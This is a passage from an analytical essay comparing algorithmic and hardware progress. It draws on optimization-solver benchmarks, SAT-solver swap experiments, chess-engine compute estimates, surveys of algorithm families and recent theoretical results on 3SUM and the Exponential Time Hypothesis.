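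The largest single gain, more than tenfold, came in 1998. Mathematicians had been developing cutting planes since the 1950s, and by the 1980s researchers had used them to solve real problems that seemed intractable with branch and bound alone. Commercial solvers nevertheless kept to the basic methods of the 1970s until CPLEX's developers added as many of the old ideas as they could. Bixby attributes the stagnation to the dominance of the existing solvers rather than to slow machines. Hardware had been a more obvious obstacle in the 1960s, when one solver had only tape for storage and so had to follow each branch to the bottom before trying another. The IBM 360 computers that followed let developers try methods that had been unworkable.

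The total of 29,530 comes from multiplying the speed-ups between successive versions, which were not measured on one fixed set of problems. When Andrea Lodi compared the first and last of these versions directly, the average speed-up was only 67.9. Over 16 years, the chained figure implies a doubling time of 1.1 years and the direct one 2.6 years. The direct figure is too low because it counts an unsolved problem as taking exactly 30,000 seconds, and the 1991 version could solve only 15 percent of the problems. The chained figure is probably too high as a typical gain. Each comparison adds problems that have only just become solvable, where improvements tend to be largest, and multiplying the results assumes that the same problem would have benefited at every step.

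Bixby continued the chain with Gurobi, which was about as fast as CPLEX when it appeared in 2009. His estimate of the speedup over Gurobi's first five versions fell from 16-fold in 2012 to 12.8-fold in 2015 and 9.3-fold in 2017, presumably because the test problems had changed. By 2017, his total for software since 1991 was 1.3 million-fold. He calculated that new software on a 1991 machine would be about 300 times faster than 1991 software on a new machine, which implies a hardware gain of roughly 4,300-fold. If Lodi's 67.9 replaces the 29,530, the software gain drops to about 2,900-fold, which is less than the hardware gain, so the old software on the new machine would be faster.

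### Twenty years of progress on the same problems

Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022), in *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*, measured hardware and algorithms in separate experiments. To measure algorithms, they ran old and new software on the same eight-core desktop computer. The old software was whichever of CPLEX, Xpress and MOSEK was fastest on each problem, in versions from about 2001. The new software was the fastest of the 2020-era versions of these and two newer solvers, Gurobi and COPT. To measure hardware, they ran unchanged programs on the desktop and on an 870-megahertz Pentium III. The desktop was 21 times as fast on 33 linear programs (ranging from 16 to nearly 47 times) and 20 times as fast on 16 network-flow problems. The gain on network-flow problems halved when other work kept all the desktop's cores busy.

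The old and new software could both solve 56 of 60 linear programs and 105 of 339 mixed-integer programs within a day. On those problems, the new software was about 9 times as fast for linear programs and 50 times as fast for mixed-integer programs. Including a 20-fold speedup from hardware, the total gains were 180-fold and 1,000-fold, respectively.

Gains on individual problems differed widely from the averages. Koch and colleagues ran nine mixed-integer problems with old software on the old machine and new software on the new one, and the total gain ranged from 33-fold to almost 44,000-fold. On the problem with the largest gain, the old combination explored 28,354 branches in 32 hours, while the new one finished in under three seconds without branching.

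The averages also leave out the problems that only the new software could solve. Of the 240 problems in a standard collection, MIPLIB 2017, the old solvers could not finish 149 within a day even on the new computer. The new solvers took 104 seconds on average. No single speed-up figure can sensibly include such problems, because the result depends on the time limit chosen for the experiment. Counting each unfinished run at the time limit gives a 37-fold gain with a one-hour limit and a 335-fold gain with a 24-hour limit. With a heavy penalty for unfinished runs, the gain reaches 8,125-fold.

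Other choices favour the new software. Developers had tuned their solvers on the MIPLIB collections, and Koch and colleagues excluded problems that the new solvers could not finish in six hours, though solvers may have made no measurable progress on those problems. The factor of 50 also includes some hardware progress, because the new solvers could use all eight cores while the old mixed-integer solvers could use only one, and the hardware tests did not count the extra cores.

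| Test | Period | Hardware factor (doubling time) | Algorithm factor (doubling time) | Algorithm rate ÷ hardware rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One production-planning model | 1988–2003 | 1,000 (1.5 years) | 43,000 (1.0 years) | 1.5 |
| Linear programs, Bixby | 1988–2004 | 1,600 (1.5 years) | 3,300 (1.4 years) | 1.1 |
| Linear programs, Koch and colleagues | about 2001–2020 | 20 (4.6 years) | 9 (6.3 years) | 0.7 |
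| Mixed-integer programs, Koch and colleagues | about 2001–2020 | 20 (4.6 years) | 50 (3.5 years) | 1.3 |

All four ratios are within Hanson's factor of two, but the last two are partly because the hardware gain was so small. A two-year doubling would have made machines about 1,000 times faster in 20 years. Hardware made these programs only 20 times faster because most of the improvement after clock speeds levelled off came from extra cores or GPUs, which solvers could not easily use. Algorithms improved at about 0.6 times the rate of a two-year doubling for mixed-integer programs and 0.3 times for linear ones.

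Advances in algorithms had begun to limit the benefit of extra cores. Most new methods for mixed-integer problems reduce the number of branches, and extra cores help most when there are many branches to explore at the same time.

### First-order methods and graphics processors

In 2012 Bixby wrote that the standard algorithms for linear programming had barely improved since 2004. Ten years later he dated the pause from about 2004 to 2015 and estimated that simplex methods had since become three times faster on large models. The pause began around the time clock speeds levelled off, as one would expect if algorithmic progress depends on hardware. But mixed-integer solvers ran on the same processors and kept improving. In Bixby's chained tests, they improved by a factor of 43 between 2009 and 2017.

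GPUs helped little at first because simplex and interior-point methods repeatedly solve systems of equations, and many of the steps have to wait for earlier ones. First-order methods mostly multiply the table of coefficients by a list of numbers, which a GPU can do in parallel. For the diet problem, such a method starts with guesses for the portions and for the price of each nutrient. In each round, it increases the portions of any food whose nutrients are worth more than the food costs and reduces the others. It then raises the price of any nutrient the diet lacks and lowers the price of any in surplus. With suitable step sizes and corrections, the guesses settle at 4/3 portions of each food and 33 cents per unit of each nutrient. Each round takes little computation, but a large problem can require a great many rounds.

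PDLP, a first-order solver that Google researchers developed for ordinary processors, speeds this up by periodically restarting from an average of recent guesses. Other researchers then adapted it for GPUs as cuPDLP. Mittelmann (2025), in *Latest Progress in Optimization Software*, compared solvers on 65 linear programs:

| Solver | Processor | Average time | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| COPT | Desktop CPU | 25.3 seconds | 65 |
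| PDLP | Desktop CPU | 421 seconds | 50 |
| cuPDLP | Nvidia H100 GPU | 47.1 seconds | 56 |
| COPT, GPU version | Nvidia H100 GPU | 21.2 seconds | 64 |

The GPU solvers look somewhat better than they should, because Mittelmann stopped them after 1,000 seconds but let the others run for 15,000, and an unfinished run is normally counted as taking the full time limit. An H100 also costs many times as much as a desktop processor, so COPT's ordinary version probably still solves more of these problems per dollar. The comparison omits CPLEX, Gurobi and Xpress because of a dispute in 2018. Gurobi advertised its speed on 99 selected MIPLIB problems and then apologised. IBM and FICO, which own CPLEX and Xpress, asked Mittelmann to remove their results, and he dropped Gurobi's too.

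The March 2026 update of Mittelmann (2019), *Benchmarking Optimization Software*, reports an average of 15.1 seconds for a newer GPU version of COPT on Nvidia's B200, again with 64 problems solved. GPUs also make some very large problems practical. One solver solved a linear program with 250 million variables in 41 minutes, although all four GPU solvers in the test failed on a shipping problem with 208 million. GPUs have helped less with mixed-integer programs. In a test of 233 such problems, Nvidia's solver running on an H100 proved its solution optimal for 57, compared with 180 for a composite of commercial solvers.

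PDLP supports the hardware-led explanation in one respect, since it was 17 times slower than the best solver on a desktop processor but became competitive on a GPU. It also makes algorithmic progress harder to define, because comparing algorithms on the same hardware gives different results depending on the hardware chosen. Replacing COPT with PDLP makes solving much slower on a CPU, yet first-order methods like PDLP are a major advance on a GPU.

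But suitable hardware alone did not produce the new solvers. By 2020, GPUs had been widely available for about a decade, yet Koch and colleagues knew of no leading solver that used them. Lu, Peng and Yang's *cuPDLPx* (2025) later ran 2.5 to 6.8 times as fast as cuPDLP on the same model of GPU, mainly because of better rules for taking steps and restarting. Mittelmann measured a smaller improvement, from 47 to 41 seconds, with a shorter time limit and some different problems. GPUs gave researchers a reason to work on first-order methods, but nothing in this history explains why the resulting gains should keep pace with the hardware.

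## Logic solvers and chess programs run on old and new machines

A swap experiment compares twenty years of improvement in programs with twenty years of improvement in machines. Researchers run new programs on old machines and old programs on new machines, and see which pair solves more problems. If they also run old programs on old machines and new programs on new machines, they can tell whether progress in one changes how much progress in the other helps. Bixby's tests of successive CPLEX versions could not show this, because every version ran on the same kind of machine.

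### Boolean satisfiability

A Boolean satisfiability (SAT) problem asks whether some way of setting variables to true or false satisfies every clause in a list. A clause is a set of alternatives, at least one of which must hold. For example:

(not a or c or d), (not a or c or not d), (not a or not c or d), (not a or not c or not d)

If a is true, every setting of c and d breaks one of the four clauses. If a is false, all four hold, so the formula is satisfiable. Engineers turn questions about circuits and software into formulas with tens of thousands of variables. A formula with n variables has 2^n settings, so checking every one is hopeless at that size.

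In the early 1990s, solvers mainly used backtracking. A solver sets one variable, works out which other values the clauses then force, and sets another. When a clause fails, it undoes its latest choice. Suppose the four clauses above belong to a larger formula with 20 other variables. A solver sets a to true, then sets the 20 others, then c. It fails whether c is true or false, so it goes back and changes the last of the 20, which did not cause the failure. It may reach the same dead end about a million times (2^20) before it tries setting a to false.

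Clause learning avoids this by working out which choices caused a failure and adding a clause that forbids them. With a and c both true, the third clause requires d to be true and the fourth requires it to be false. The solver therefore adds (not a or not c) and jumps straight back to its choice of a. Now c must be false, the first two clauses conflict over d, and the solver learns (not a). It reaches this answer after two failures, whatever values the other 20 variables have.

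### The time-leap experiment

Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, ran old and new solvers on a 467-megahertz Pentium III from 1999 and a 2.6-gigahertz Intel Xeon from 2019. They used 200 problems, with limits of 900 seconds and 512 megabytes of memory for each. The problems were difficult to choose because a modern solver finished almost all of a collection from the early 1990s in under a second each, while some recent competition problems were too large for the old machine. Most of the chosen problems came from competitions around 2009 to 2012.

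| Solver | Year | Solved on the 1999 machine | Solved on the 2019 machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jerusat | 2003 | 38 | 71 |
| siege | 2003 | 43 | 96 |
| Forklift | 2003 | 43 | 105 |
| *Average of the old solvers* | | 41 | 91 |
| Glucose | 2016 | 105 | 188 |
| CaDiCaL | 2019 | 100 | 184 |
| MapleSat19 | 2019 | 72 | 187 |
| *Average of the new solvers* | | 92 | 186 |

New solvers on the old machine solved 92 problems, compared with 91 for old solvers on the new machine. If a problem counts as solved when any of the three solvers in a group solves it, the old solvers on the new machine lead by 134 to 124. But the machines are 20 years apart and the solvers only 13 to 16, so algorithms achieved about as much in less time. Fichte and colleagues left out parallel solvers because the old machine had no comparable hardware to run them on, so their results show the hardware gain only for single-threaded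 programs.

Going from old solvers on the old machine to new solvers on the new one adds 145 solved problems, and whichever upgrade comes second accounts for about two-thirds of that gain. If the machine changes first, hardware adds about 50 problems and software 95. If the software changes first, it adds about 51 and hardware 94.

This doesn't necessarily mean that better solvers made better use of the hardware. The new machine roughly doubled the scores of both groups, so the proportional gain was similar. There were also only 200 problems, and the new solvers were close to solving them all.

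The interaction is much clearer for solvers without clause learning. The computer scientist Donald Knuth wrote solvers of several generations in a uniform style and without hardware-specific tricks, so differences between them mostly reflect the methods. His plain backtracking solver solved 6 problems on both the 1999 and 2019 machines. A version that looks ahead before choosing went from 16 to 19, and his clause-learning solver went from 30 to 98. Clause learning therefore solved 5 times as many problems as plain backtracking on the old machine and about 16 times as many on the new one. Satz, a backtracking solver from 1998, went only from 7 to 9.

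Much faster hardware can help so little because the search grows exponentially with the number of variables. If each additional variable doubles the work, a machine 64 times as fast can handle only six more variables in the same time. The choice of problems probably matters too, because the collection's compilers selected them by their difficulty for the solvers of about 2009 to 2012, when clause learning was standard. Many were presumably slightly too hard for a clause-learning solver on the old machine but far too hard for a backtracking solver on either machine.

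Newer programs can also depend on newer hardware. MapleSat19 won the 2019 SAT Race, but on the 1999 machine it solved 33 fewer problems than Glucose. Fichte and colleagues had no firm explanation, but suspected that its data structures needed large caches (fast memory close to the processor) and that its developers had tuned it for modern machines. Running such a program on an old computer understates how much researchers could have improved algorithms for that computer if they had kept designing for it.

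The first version of the experiment seemed to show a stronger interaction between hardware and algorithms. Fichte and colleagues reported that Grasp, an early clause-learning solver from 1996, solved 73 problems on the old machine and 76 on the new one, but they had not checked the answers. Biere, Fleury and colleagues (2023) called the experiment "bogus" in *The SAT Museum*, pointing out that another old solver, zChaff, had declared an unsatisfiable formula satisfiable within a tenth of a second, before making any choices. Grasp made the same mistake. The revised version, which supplies the figures above, checks the answers and drops both solvers, Grasp because of a bug in how it reads problems and zChaff because it gave nine wrong answers. The original had put new solvers on the old machine ahead by 94 problems to 80, but that lead disappeared once Forklift and Jerusat replaced the faulty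 solvers.

Biere and colleagues repaired 24 historical solvers, most of them competition winners, and ran them on identical machines from 2016. On six sets of competition problems from 2002 to 2022, newer solvers consistently solved more. Solvers improved slowly in most years but jumped ahead every three to five years, such as around 2006, when they began simplifying formulas before searching. The researchers acknowledge a stake in the result because they develop solvers or organise the competitions. Developers also tune new solvers on earlier competition problems, although those of the 2022 winner could not have used that year's set.

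### Turning chess ratings into compute

Counts of solved problems do not say how much faster a machine would have to be to make up for an older program. Chess ratings can. In the Elo system, a player rated D points above an opponent has an expected score of

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. A 200-point lead gives an expected score of 76 percent, and a 400-point lead gives 91 percent.

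Researchers convert a rating gain into compute by running one program at several speeds and measuring how many points each doubling of speed adds. Suppose a new program is 350 points stronger than an old one on the same machine, and the old one gains 70 points per doubling. The old program would need five doublings, or 32 times as much compute, to catch up.

Doubling the number of positions a chess program searches helps less as the search grows. Houdini 3 gained 303 points when its search grew from 2,000 to 4,000 positions per move, but only 79 when it grew from 2 million to 4 million. At the first rate, a 350-point improvement is equivalent to about twice the compute, and at the second, about 22 times.

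*Measuring hardware overhang* (Hippke, 2020) used this approach to estimate how well a modern program would have played on early computers. Stockfish 8, a leading program released in 2016, played 10,000 matches against slowed-down copies of itself and some older programs. Hippke controlled its speed by limiting how many positions it could search, then used old benchmark results to identify machines that could have searched that many. Stockfish matched world champion Garry Kasparov's rating of about 2,850 at the speed of a 100-megahertz Intel 486 from 1994. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat Kasparov in 1997, needed 30 processors and 480 special-purpose chess chips.

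Hippke estimates that the better algorithms were worth at most slightly more than ten years of hardware progress, or a factor of 100 to 1,000 in compute. The advantage was smaller at the speeds of even older machines, which can search too few positions for any program to play well.

The test did not use an actual 486, and it gave Stockfish the same amount of memory at every speed, more than most early machines had. A larger problem is that some of a modern program's knowledge comes from playing or analysing huge numbers of games on fast computers, and running the finished program slowly does not remove that knowledge. Part of the measured algorithmic gain therefore comes from better hardware, as the hardware-led explanation predicts.

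### Choosing the level of play

In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano offered a prize of up to $10,000 for a swap experiment that would address these problems. He divided progress into better software, bigger computers, and software better adapted to bigger computers. The third is hard to measure because programmers design for the machines they have.

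Christiano proposed two matches between an old program and a new one. In the first, the old program runs on its original hardware, and the test is how little compute the new program needs to beat it. This measures improvement at the task the old program was built for. In the second, the new program runs on modern hardware, and the test is how much compute the old program needs to compete. This measures the same improvement plus adaptation to bigger computers. In Christiano's hypothetical example, the new program wins the first match with 1 percent of the old hardware's compute, and the old program needs 10,000 times the modern hardware's compute in the second. The algorithmic gain is 100-fold by the first match and 10,000-fold by the second, so adaptation accounts for a factor of 100.

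In a comment that *Biological Anchors* reproduces, Christiano later used Hippke's graphs to compare the gains from algorithms and hardware since Fritz won the 1995 World Computer Chess Championship. He estimated that modern algorithms would have let a competitor win with about 50 times less compute, while modern hardware would have cut the cost of winning by well over 1,000 times. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms contributed at most 36 percent of the combined gain and improved at most 0.57 times as fast as hardware.

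For play at the 2015 level, however, Christiano thought software progress looked far more important, because the old algorithms basically could not reach that level even with more compute. On a graph of rating against compute, the algorithmic gain is the horizontal distance between the old program's curve and the new one's. This distance grows at higher ratings because the old curve flattens while the new one is still rising, whereas the hardware gain is the same at every rating. If the old program needed a million times as much compute as the new one to reach some higher rating, and hardware had improved 1,000-fold, the algorithms' share would be 67 percent.

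Hippke (2021), in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, tried the second match and found the gap too large to measure. Rebel 6, from a family of programs among the strongest of the 1980s and 1990s, lost all 1,000 of its games against a modern Stockfish. Hippke then compared two programs closer in strength, the 2013 and 2021 versions of Stockfish. The older version needed 32 times the compute to match the newer one. Over the same eight years, a good desktop processor costing less than $1,000 became about eight times as fast at running Stockfish, partly because it had more cores. Algorithms therefore doubled in efficiency every 1.6 years, about 1.7 times as often as hardware doubled in speed, which took 2.7 years. Hippke tested only fast games of 30 seconds or less, and longer ones could give a different result.

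Even for these two versions, the split between hardware and software depends on how it is measured. Eight times the compute raised the 2013 version's rating by 189 points. The newer software was 379 points stronger on a rating list that includes many programs, and 631 points stronger in Stockfish's tests against its own earlier versions, though those tests exaggerate differences. Hippke concluded that compute explains 30 to 50 percent of progress, but those percentages are the hardware gain divided by the software gain. As a share of the two gains combined, hardware accounts for 23 to 33 percent. Measured in doublings of compute, it accounts for three out of eight, or 38 percent.

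*The Importance of (Exponentially More)* (2022) attributes more of the improvement to hardware. It reports that computing power explains 49 to 94 percent of the improvement across chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration, and that steady gains required exponential growth in computing power. These percentages are statistical estimates, though, and don't come from swapping programs between old and new machines. Machines and programs improved during the same years, and if some of the better programs depended on better machines, it is unclear how much of the improvement to attribute to each.

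In the same discussion as Christiano's comment, Mark Xu suggested a rule for dividing credit between hardware and algorithms. Each algorithm benefits from more compute only within a certain range, and a new algorithm may both use compute more efficiently and extend that range. Xu would credit algorithms with the efficiency and hardware with most of the gains from the wider range. But the extra compute would have been nearly useless without the new algorithm, just as twenty years of hardware progress did nothing for Knuth's backtracking solver. One could equally credit the algorithm with those gains, or credit both.

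The right comparison between hardware and algorithms depends on its purpose. The 50-fold saving at the old level of play is the better guide for predicting how far a research team with much better algorithms could get on today's computers. The higher target is more relevant for explaining how programs reached their present strength, but the contributions of hardware and algorithms cannot be fully separated at that level. For chess since 1995, hardware improved faster than algorithms if the target is the old level of play, but more slowly if it is the modern one, so the two rates are equal at some level in between.

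## How typical fast algorithmic progress is

Optimization solvers, SAT solvers and chess programs have all improved at rates comparable to hardware, but people measured them partly because they were already known for fast progress. If most other algorithms have improved slowly or not at all, the match with hardware may reflect which problems people report on more than how computing advances.

### Grace's six domains

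Grace looked at SAT solving, game playing, factoring large numbers, physics simulation, operations research and machine learning. She worked mostly from published records rather than running old programs on new machines. She estimated the share due to algorithms by subtracting an approximate contribution from hardware from the total improvement, often assuming that people had used the best machines of the time.

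Estimates of algorithmic progress in chess depend heavily on how much of the improvement is attributed to hardware. The best chess programs gained about 50 Elo points a year for four decades. By a rule of thumb from chess forums, each doubling of processor speed adds 60 points. Hardware then accounts for 30 of the 50 points if speed doubles every two years, and 40 if it doubles every 18 months. An older estimate of 200 points for each sixfold increase in speed is about 77 per doubling, which at the 18-month pace would account for the entire gain. Grace thought that implausible, since newer programs clearly beat older ones on equal hardware, and she put hardware's share at roughly half.

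| Domain | Rate of progress | Hardware's share |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | 50 Elo points a year | About half, very uncertain |
| Go | One handicap stone a year | About half |
| Physics simulations | Varies by application | About half |
| Mixed-integer programming | Speed doubles every year | Excluded by using fixed hardware |
| SAT competitions | 5–15% a year | Mostly excluded |
| Factoring | 5.5 more digits a year | Unclear |
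| Machine learning | Shrinking gains in percentage accuracy | Not separated |

Several of these domains fall outside Grace's estimated range of 50 to 100 percent of hardware gains. Mixed-integer programming doubled its performance each year, which is twice Hanson's hardware rate, while an improvement of 5 to 15 percent a year is only 14 to 40 percent of that rate. Factoring and machine learning give no usable ratio, so the estimate seems to be based mainly on chess, Go and physics. *Trends in algorithmic progress* (2017), a reference page from the research group AI Impacts, repeats the estimate "with low confidence".

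The SAT figure deserves more weight than most, because the competition organisers publish every result, whether or not it shows progress. Grace compared the fastest times on 189 industrial and handcrafted problems that appeared in consecutive competitions. Between 2007 and 2009, on identical machines, the average time fell by a quarter, a gain of 15 percent a year. It fell by 59 percent over the next two years, though by then the organisers had moved to newer machines with more memory. Times fell fastest on difficult problems, by 24 percent a year for those that had taken over 100 seconds, compared with 9 percent for those that had taken less than one.

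Progress looks much faster on problems that people choose afterwards. The SAT researcher João Marques-Silva collected examples to illustrate how fast solvers had improved, and one of them took 1,805 seconds to solve in 1994 and a hundredth of a second in 2001. That is a 180,000-fold gain in seven years, or a doubling of speed about every five months, although it is unclear how much of the gain came from faster machines.

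Grace warned about this bias herself. She advised readers to trust competitions over retrospective surveys, to prefer problems that someone singled out before performance on them improved, and to consider why an author was reporting progress. Her physics examples came from a 2004 report that made the case for large-scale simulation, and she suspected they were chosen to impress. In one, simulations of magnetic materials gained a factor of 1,000 from hardware between 1970 and 1995 and another factor of 10 million from algorithms. The algorithmic rate was 2.3 times the hardware rate, which exceeds even Hanson's factor of two. She also expected easily measured qualities such as speed to improve faster than vaguer ones, because researchers aim at what they can measure.

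### Worst-case running time

Comparing many different algorithms requires a measure that does not depend on test problems. Theorists use worst-case running time, the largest number of operations an algorithm can take on any input of size n. They usually keep only the fastest-growing term and drop constant multipliers, so an algorithm that takes 0.5(n² + n) operations counts as n².

Suppose a simple method for sorting n items takes n² operations and a better one takes n log₂ n. For 1,000 items, the simple method takes a million operations and the better one about 10,000, a 100-fold saving. For a billion items, the simple method takes 10^18 operations and the better one 30 billion, a 33-million-fold saving. At a billion operations per second, sorting those billion items would take 32 years with the simple method and 30 seconds with the better one.

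The choice of n can therefore determine whether algorithms appear to improve faster or slower than hardware. If the better method arrived after 40 years, its gain would average 12 percent a year on the short list and 54 percent on the long one. Hanson's hardware rate, 41 percent a year, lies between them.

### The textbook survey

Sherry and Thompson took their problems from 57 textbooks, covering 11 areas of computer science and the decades since the 1960s. They included a problem if a textbook's authors thought it important enough to discuss and at least one research paper addressed it. The result was 113 algorithm families, each made up of a problem and the algorithms that solve it exactly. They used more than 1,100 papers to work out when each family's worst-case running time had improved and by how much. On average, a family had eight algorithms but only 1.44 improvements after the first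 algorithm.

They then converted the gains to yearly rates for three input sizes and compared those rates with the growth in processor performance from 1978 to 2017. The last column here uses Hanson's hardware rate instead, for consistency with the earlier comparisons.

| Input size | Families that outpaced hardware | Median gain per year | Median algorithm rate ÷ Hanson's hardware rate |
|---|---|---|---|
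| 1 thousand | 18% | 6% | 0.17 |
| 1 million | 30% | 15% | 0.41 |
| 1 billion | 43% | 28% | 0.72 |

The median algorithm family improved faster than hardware only for inputs of about a trillion items or more. Just under half of the families improved little or not at all, even on large inputs, while 14 percent improved by more than 1,000 percent a year.

Most of the extreme gains come from replacing an exponential algorithm with a polynomial one, whose running time grows only as a fixed power of n. Faster machines could not have achieved the same, as the backtracking SAT solvers showed. But the starting point is often a brute-force method that nobody could have used on a large input, so a yearly rate of improvement based on it mostly reflects how slow that method was. For example, the obvious way to find the best search tree for a set of items takes exponential time. In 1971 Donald Knuth published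 a method that takes n³ time, and other researchers reached n log n in the same year.

Algorithms also improve in jumps. In 1977 the first method for finding the stretch of a list with the largest sum took n³ operations for a list of n numbers. By 1982 there was a method that took n. For a million numbers, that is a trillionfold improvement. It averages 87 percent a year from 1977 to 2021, but all of it came in the first five years. No method can have operations that grow more slowly than n, because a program has to read the whole list.

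That limit also explains some of the slow families. *The Impact of Approximation on Algorithmic Progress* (Li, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work which found that about half of the problems surveyed already have an algorithm with the best possible growth rate. More research effort or computing power can't improve the growth rate for those problems.

Algorithmic progress also differed from hardware progress in its timing. In the 1970s, researchers improved 34 percent of the algorithm families then known, and the share fell in later decades. Nordhaus found that the price of computation fell fastest between 1985 and 1995, after this kind of algorithmic progress had slowed.

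Worst-case analysis that ignores constant multipliers could exaggerate progress if newer algorithms have larger ones. Sherry and Thompson checked this by reconstructing the full number of steps for 65 percent of their algorithm families, and the gains were nearly the same. A more serious problem is that worst-case times leave out much of what makes software faster in practice. Clause learning and cutting planes made SAT and integer-programming solvers much faster without removing the exponential worst case, and the survey doesn't count replacing one exponential algorithm with another as progress. A family can therefore show no progress by this measure even while programs for it improve as fast as hardware.

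### Approximate and parallel algorithms

Sherry and Thompson counted only exact algorithms, so they could have missed progress from methods that accept a small error. The travelling-salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of stops, shows how much faster such methods can be. An exact solution for 85,900 stops took 136 processor-years. An approximate algorithm can take minutes to find a route through up to 100,000 stops that is at most 1.5 times as long as the shortest.

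Li and colleagues looked for gains from approximation in 118 problems, largely the same ones. For about a fifth of them, approximation had significantly reduced how fast the running time grows with input size. At the input sizes and error tolerances they tried, approximation gave no noticeable speed-up for 85 to 90 percent of the problems and an enormous speed-up for most of the rest. Between a quarter and a third of the problems thought to have no polynomial-time exact algorithm have a polynomial-time approximate one. Allowing approximation raised the share of problems solvable in linear time or better from 35 to 43 percent.

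Approximation thus mostly adds very large gains for a few problems and leaves progress on the typical problem unchanged. These gains are also hard to compare with gains from hardware, because an approximate algorithm gives a different result. If it finds a route that may be 50 percent longer than the shortest one, the computation saved counts as algorithmic progress only for users who would have accepted the longer route all along.

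Parallel algorithms, which divide work among many processors, are more widespread. Li and colleagues cite a 2024 thesis by Tontici, who found a parallel algorithm for more than half of the problems in a similar list. The speed-up is typically 10- to 100-fold on a personal computer and up to about a millionfold on a supercomputer. These algorithms do not reduce the total number of operations, so most of the gain comes from hardware, although someone had to invent the algorithm before the extra processors could help.

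### The theoretical results of October 2026

In October 2026, researchers and AI systems broke several barriers that had stood for decades, but this did not make everyday programs noticeably faster. One barrier was for 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether any three of n numbers add up to zero. The textbook method takes n² operations, and nobody had previously reduced the exponent. In *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026) proved that n^1.9992 is enough. They also reduced the exponent for finding the shortest paths between all pairs of points in a network from 3 to 2.9995. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, discovered the central algorithm, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened it.

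The new method for 3SUM reduces the work by a factor of n^0.0008. At n = 1 billion this factor is 1.017, so the method does 1.6 percent less work, ignoring constant factors. If each of its steps took even 2 percent longer than a step of the old method, it would be slower overall. The input would have to contain 2^1250 numbers, or about 10^376, for the new method to halve the work. Alman and Vassilevska Williams call the constants "enormous" and the algorithms potentially impractical in their current form.

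The result matters much more in theory, because researchers had already found ways to convert many problems into one another. They built these conversions mainly as evidence that certain problems are hard, since if 3SUM is hard and can be converted into a second problem, the second must be hard too. But a conversion also means that a faster algorithm for the second problem gives a faster one for the first. The new result therefore gives slightly better exponents for dozens of problems that convert into 3SUM or shortest paths, including versions of the knapsack problem and the comparison of tree-shaped data. Problems known only to be at least as hard as 3SUM, such as finding three points in a plane that lie on one line, do not benefit. A count of improved algorithm families would rise sharply, although hardly any program would run faster.

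Later that month, OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. It concerned 3-SAT, the form of SAT in which each clause has at most three alternatives, and held that the worst-case time for n variables must grow at least as fast as 2^(εn) for some fixed ε above zero. The new algorithms take

2^O(n log log n / √log n)

where the O allows for a constant multiplier in the exponent. The fraction log log n / √log n shrinks towards zero as n grows, so no fixed ε works. But it shrinks very slowly. With logarithms to base 2, it is 0.97 for a million variables and still 0.32 for 2^1000 variables.

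In *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, Majdoddin (2026) calculated how large a formula must be before Anthropic's algorithm beats the best older ones. Even after several improvements, the threshold was about 2^420 (10^126) clauses for formulas with as many clauses as variables, and about 2^(8.6 billion) variables for 3-SAT in general. Better constants would not close the gap, since Majdoddin also showed that a broad class of similar algorithms cannot beat the older ones on general 3-SAT below about 2^6000 variables. Engineers' formulas have tens of thousands of variables, and the clause-learning solvers they use never depended on whether the exponential time hypothesis was true.

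The refutation matters more to theorists, who had used the hypothesis to prove that many other problems have no fast algorithm. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) shows that many of those results survive almost intact if a weaker conjecture from 1990 holds. For example, consider the problem of finding a round trip through all n points of a network drawn without crossing lines. The old hypothesis ruled out any algorithm whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than √n, and the weaker conjecture still rules out an exponent of n^0.49. Russell Impagliazzo, who proposed the refuted hypothesis with Ramamohan Paturi, expected almost nobody to see immediate consequences, according to The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026). Ryan Williams, who had long doubted the hypothesis, called the refutation a theoretical result but thought it opened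 the way to much more efficient computing.

### How far selection weakens the coincidence

Algorithms in general have not matched hardware's rate of improvement. Nearly half of the textbook families hardly improved, and 14 percent improved far faster than any machine. About two-fifths fall in between, and not all of those are within Hanson's factor of two. The median matches hardware only if one chooses a large enough input.

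Selection may also push the reported rates of algorithmic progress towards the hardware rate, from both above and below. People seldom publicise problems on which algorithms have not improved. Very large gains are hard to measure, because timing a gain directly requires the old program to finish. If an experimenter allows each run a day and cannot reliably measure less than a hundredth of a second, the largest measurable gain is 8.6 million-fold. Over 20 years, that is 2.3 times Hanson's hardware rate. Some clustering near the hardware rate would therefore appear even if hardware and algorithmic progress were unrelated.

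This does not fully explain the coincidence. Koch and colleagues used standard problem collections instead of one showcase example and still found algorithmic rates of 0.7 and 1.3 times the hardware rate. In the SAT swap experiment, two decades of hardware progress and slightly less of algorithmic progress achieved about the same. Both fields are famous for their progress, but they are also commercially important, and an unweighted list of textbook problems is a poor guide to where the world spends its computing time. Any common cause still has to explain why algorithms roughly kept pace with hardware on some heavily studied problems that had room to improve. It must do so without also predicting fast progress for the many families that stood still, at least those that had not already reached their limit.

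## Training neural networks

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts them repeatedly so that the network does better on examples. More compute usually improves the result a little further, so training has no fixed number of operations that completes it, as sorting a list does. To measure algorithmic progress, researchers therefore choose a level of performance and work out how much training compute each year's methods need to reach it.

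### From lower loss to less compute

A language model learns by predicting the next word of a text. It gives every possible word a probability, and its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the word that actually came next. Even a perfect predictor would have some loss, because people do not write predictably. Above that floor, the loss falls roughly as a power of the training compute C:

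excess loss = A / C^α

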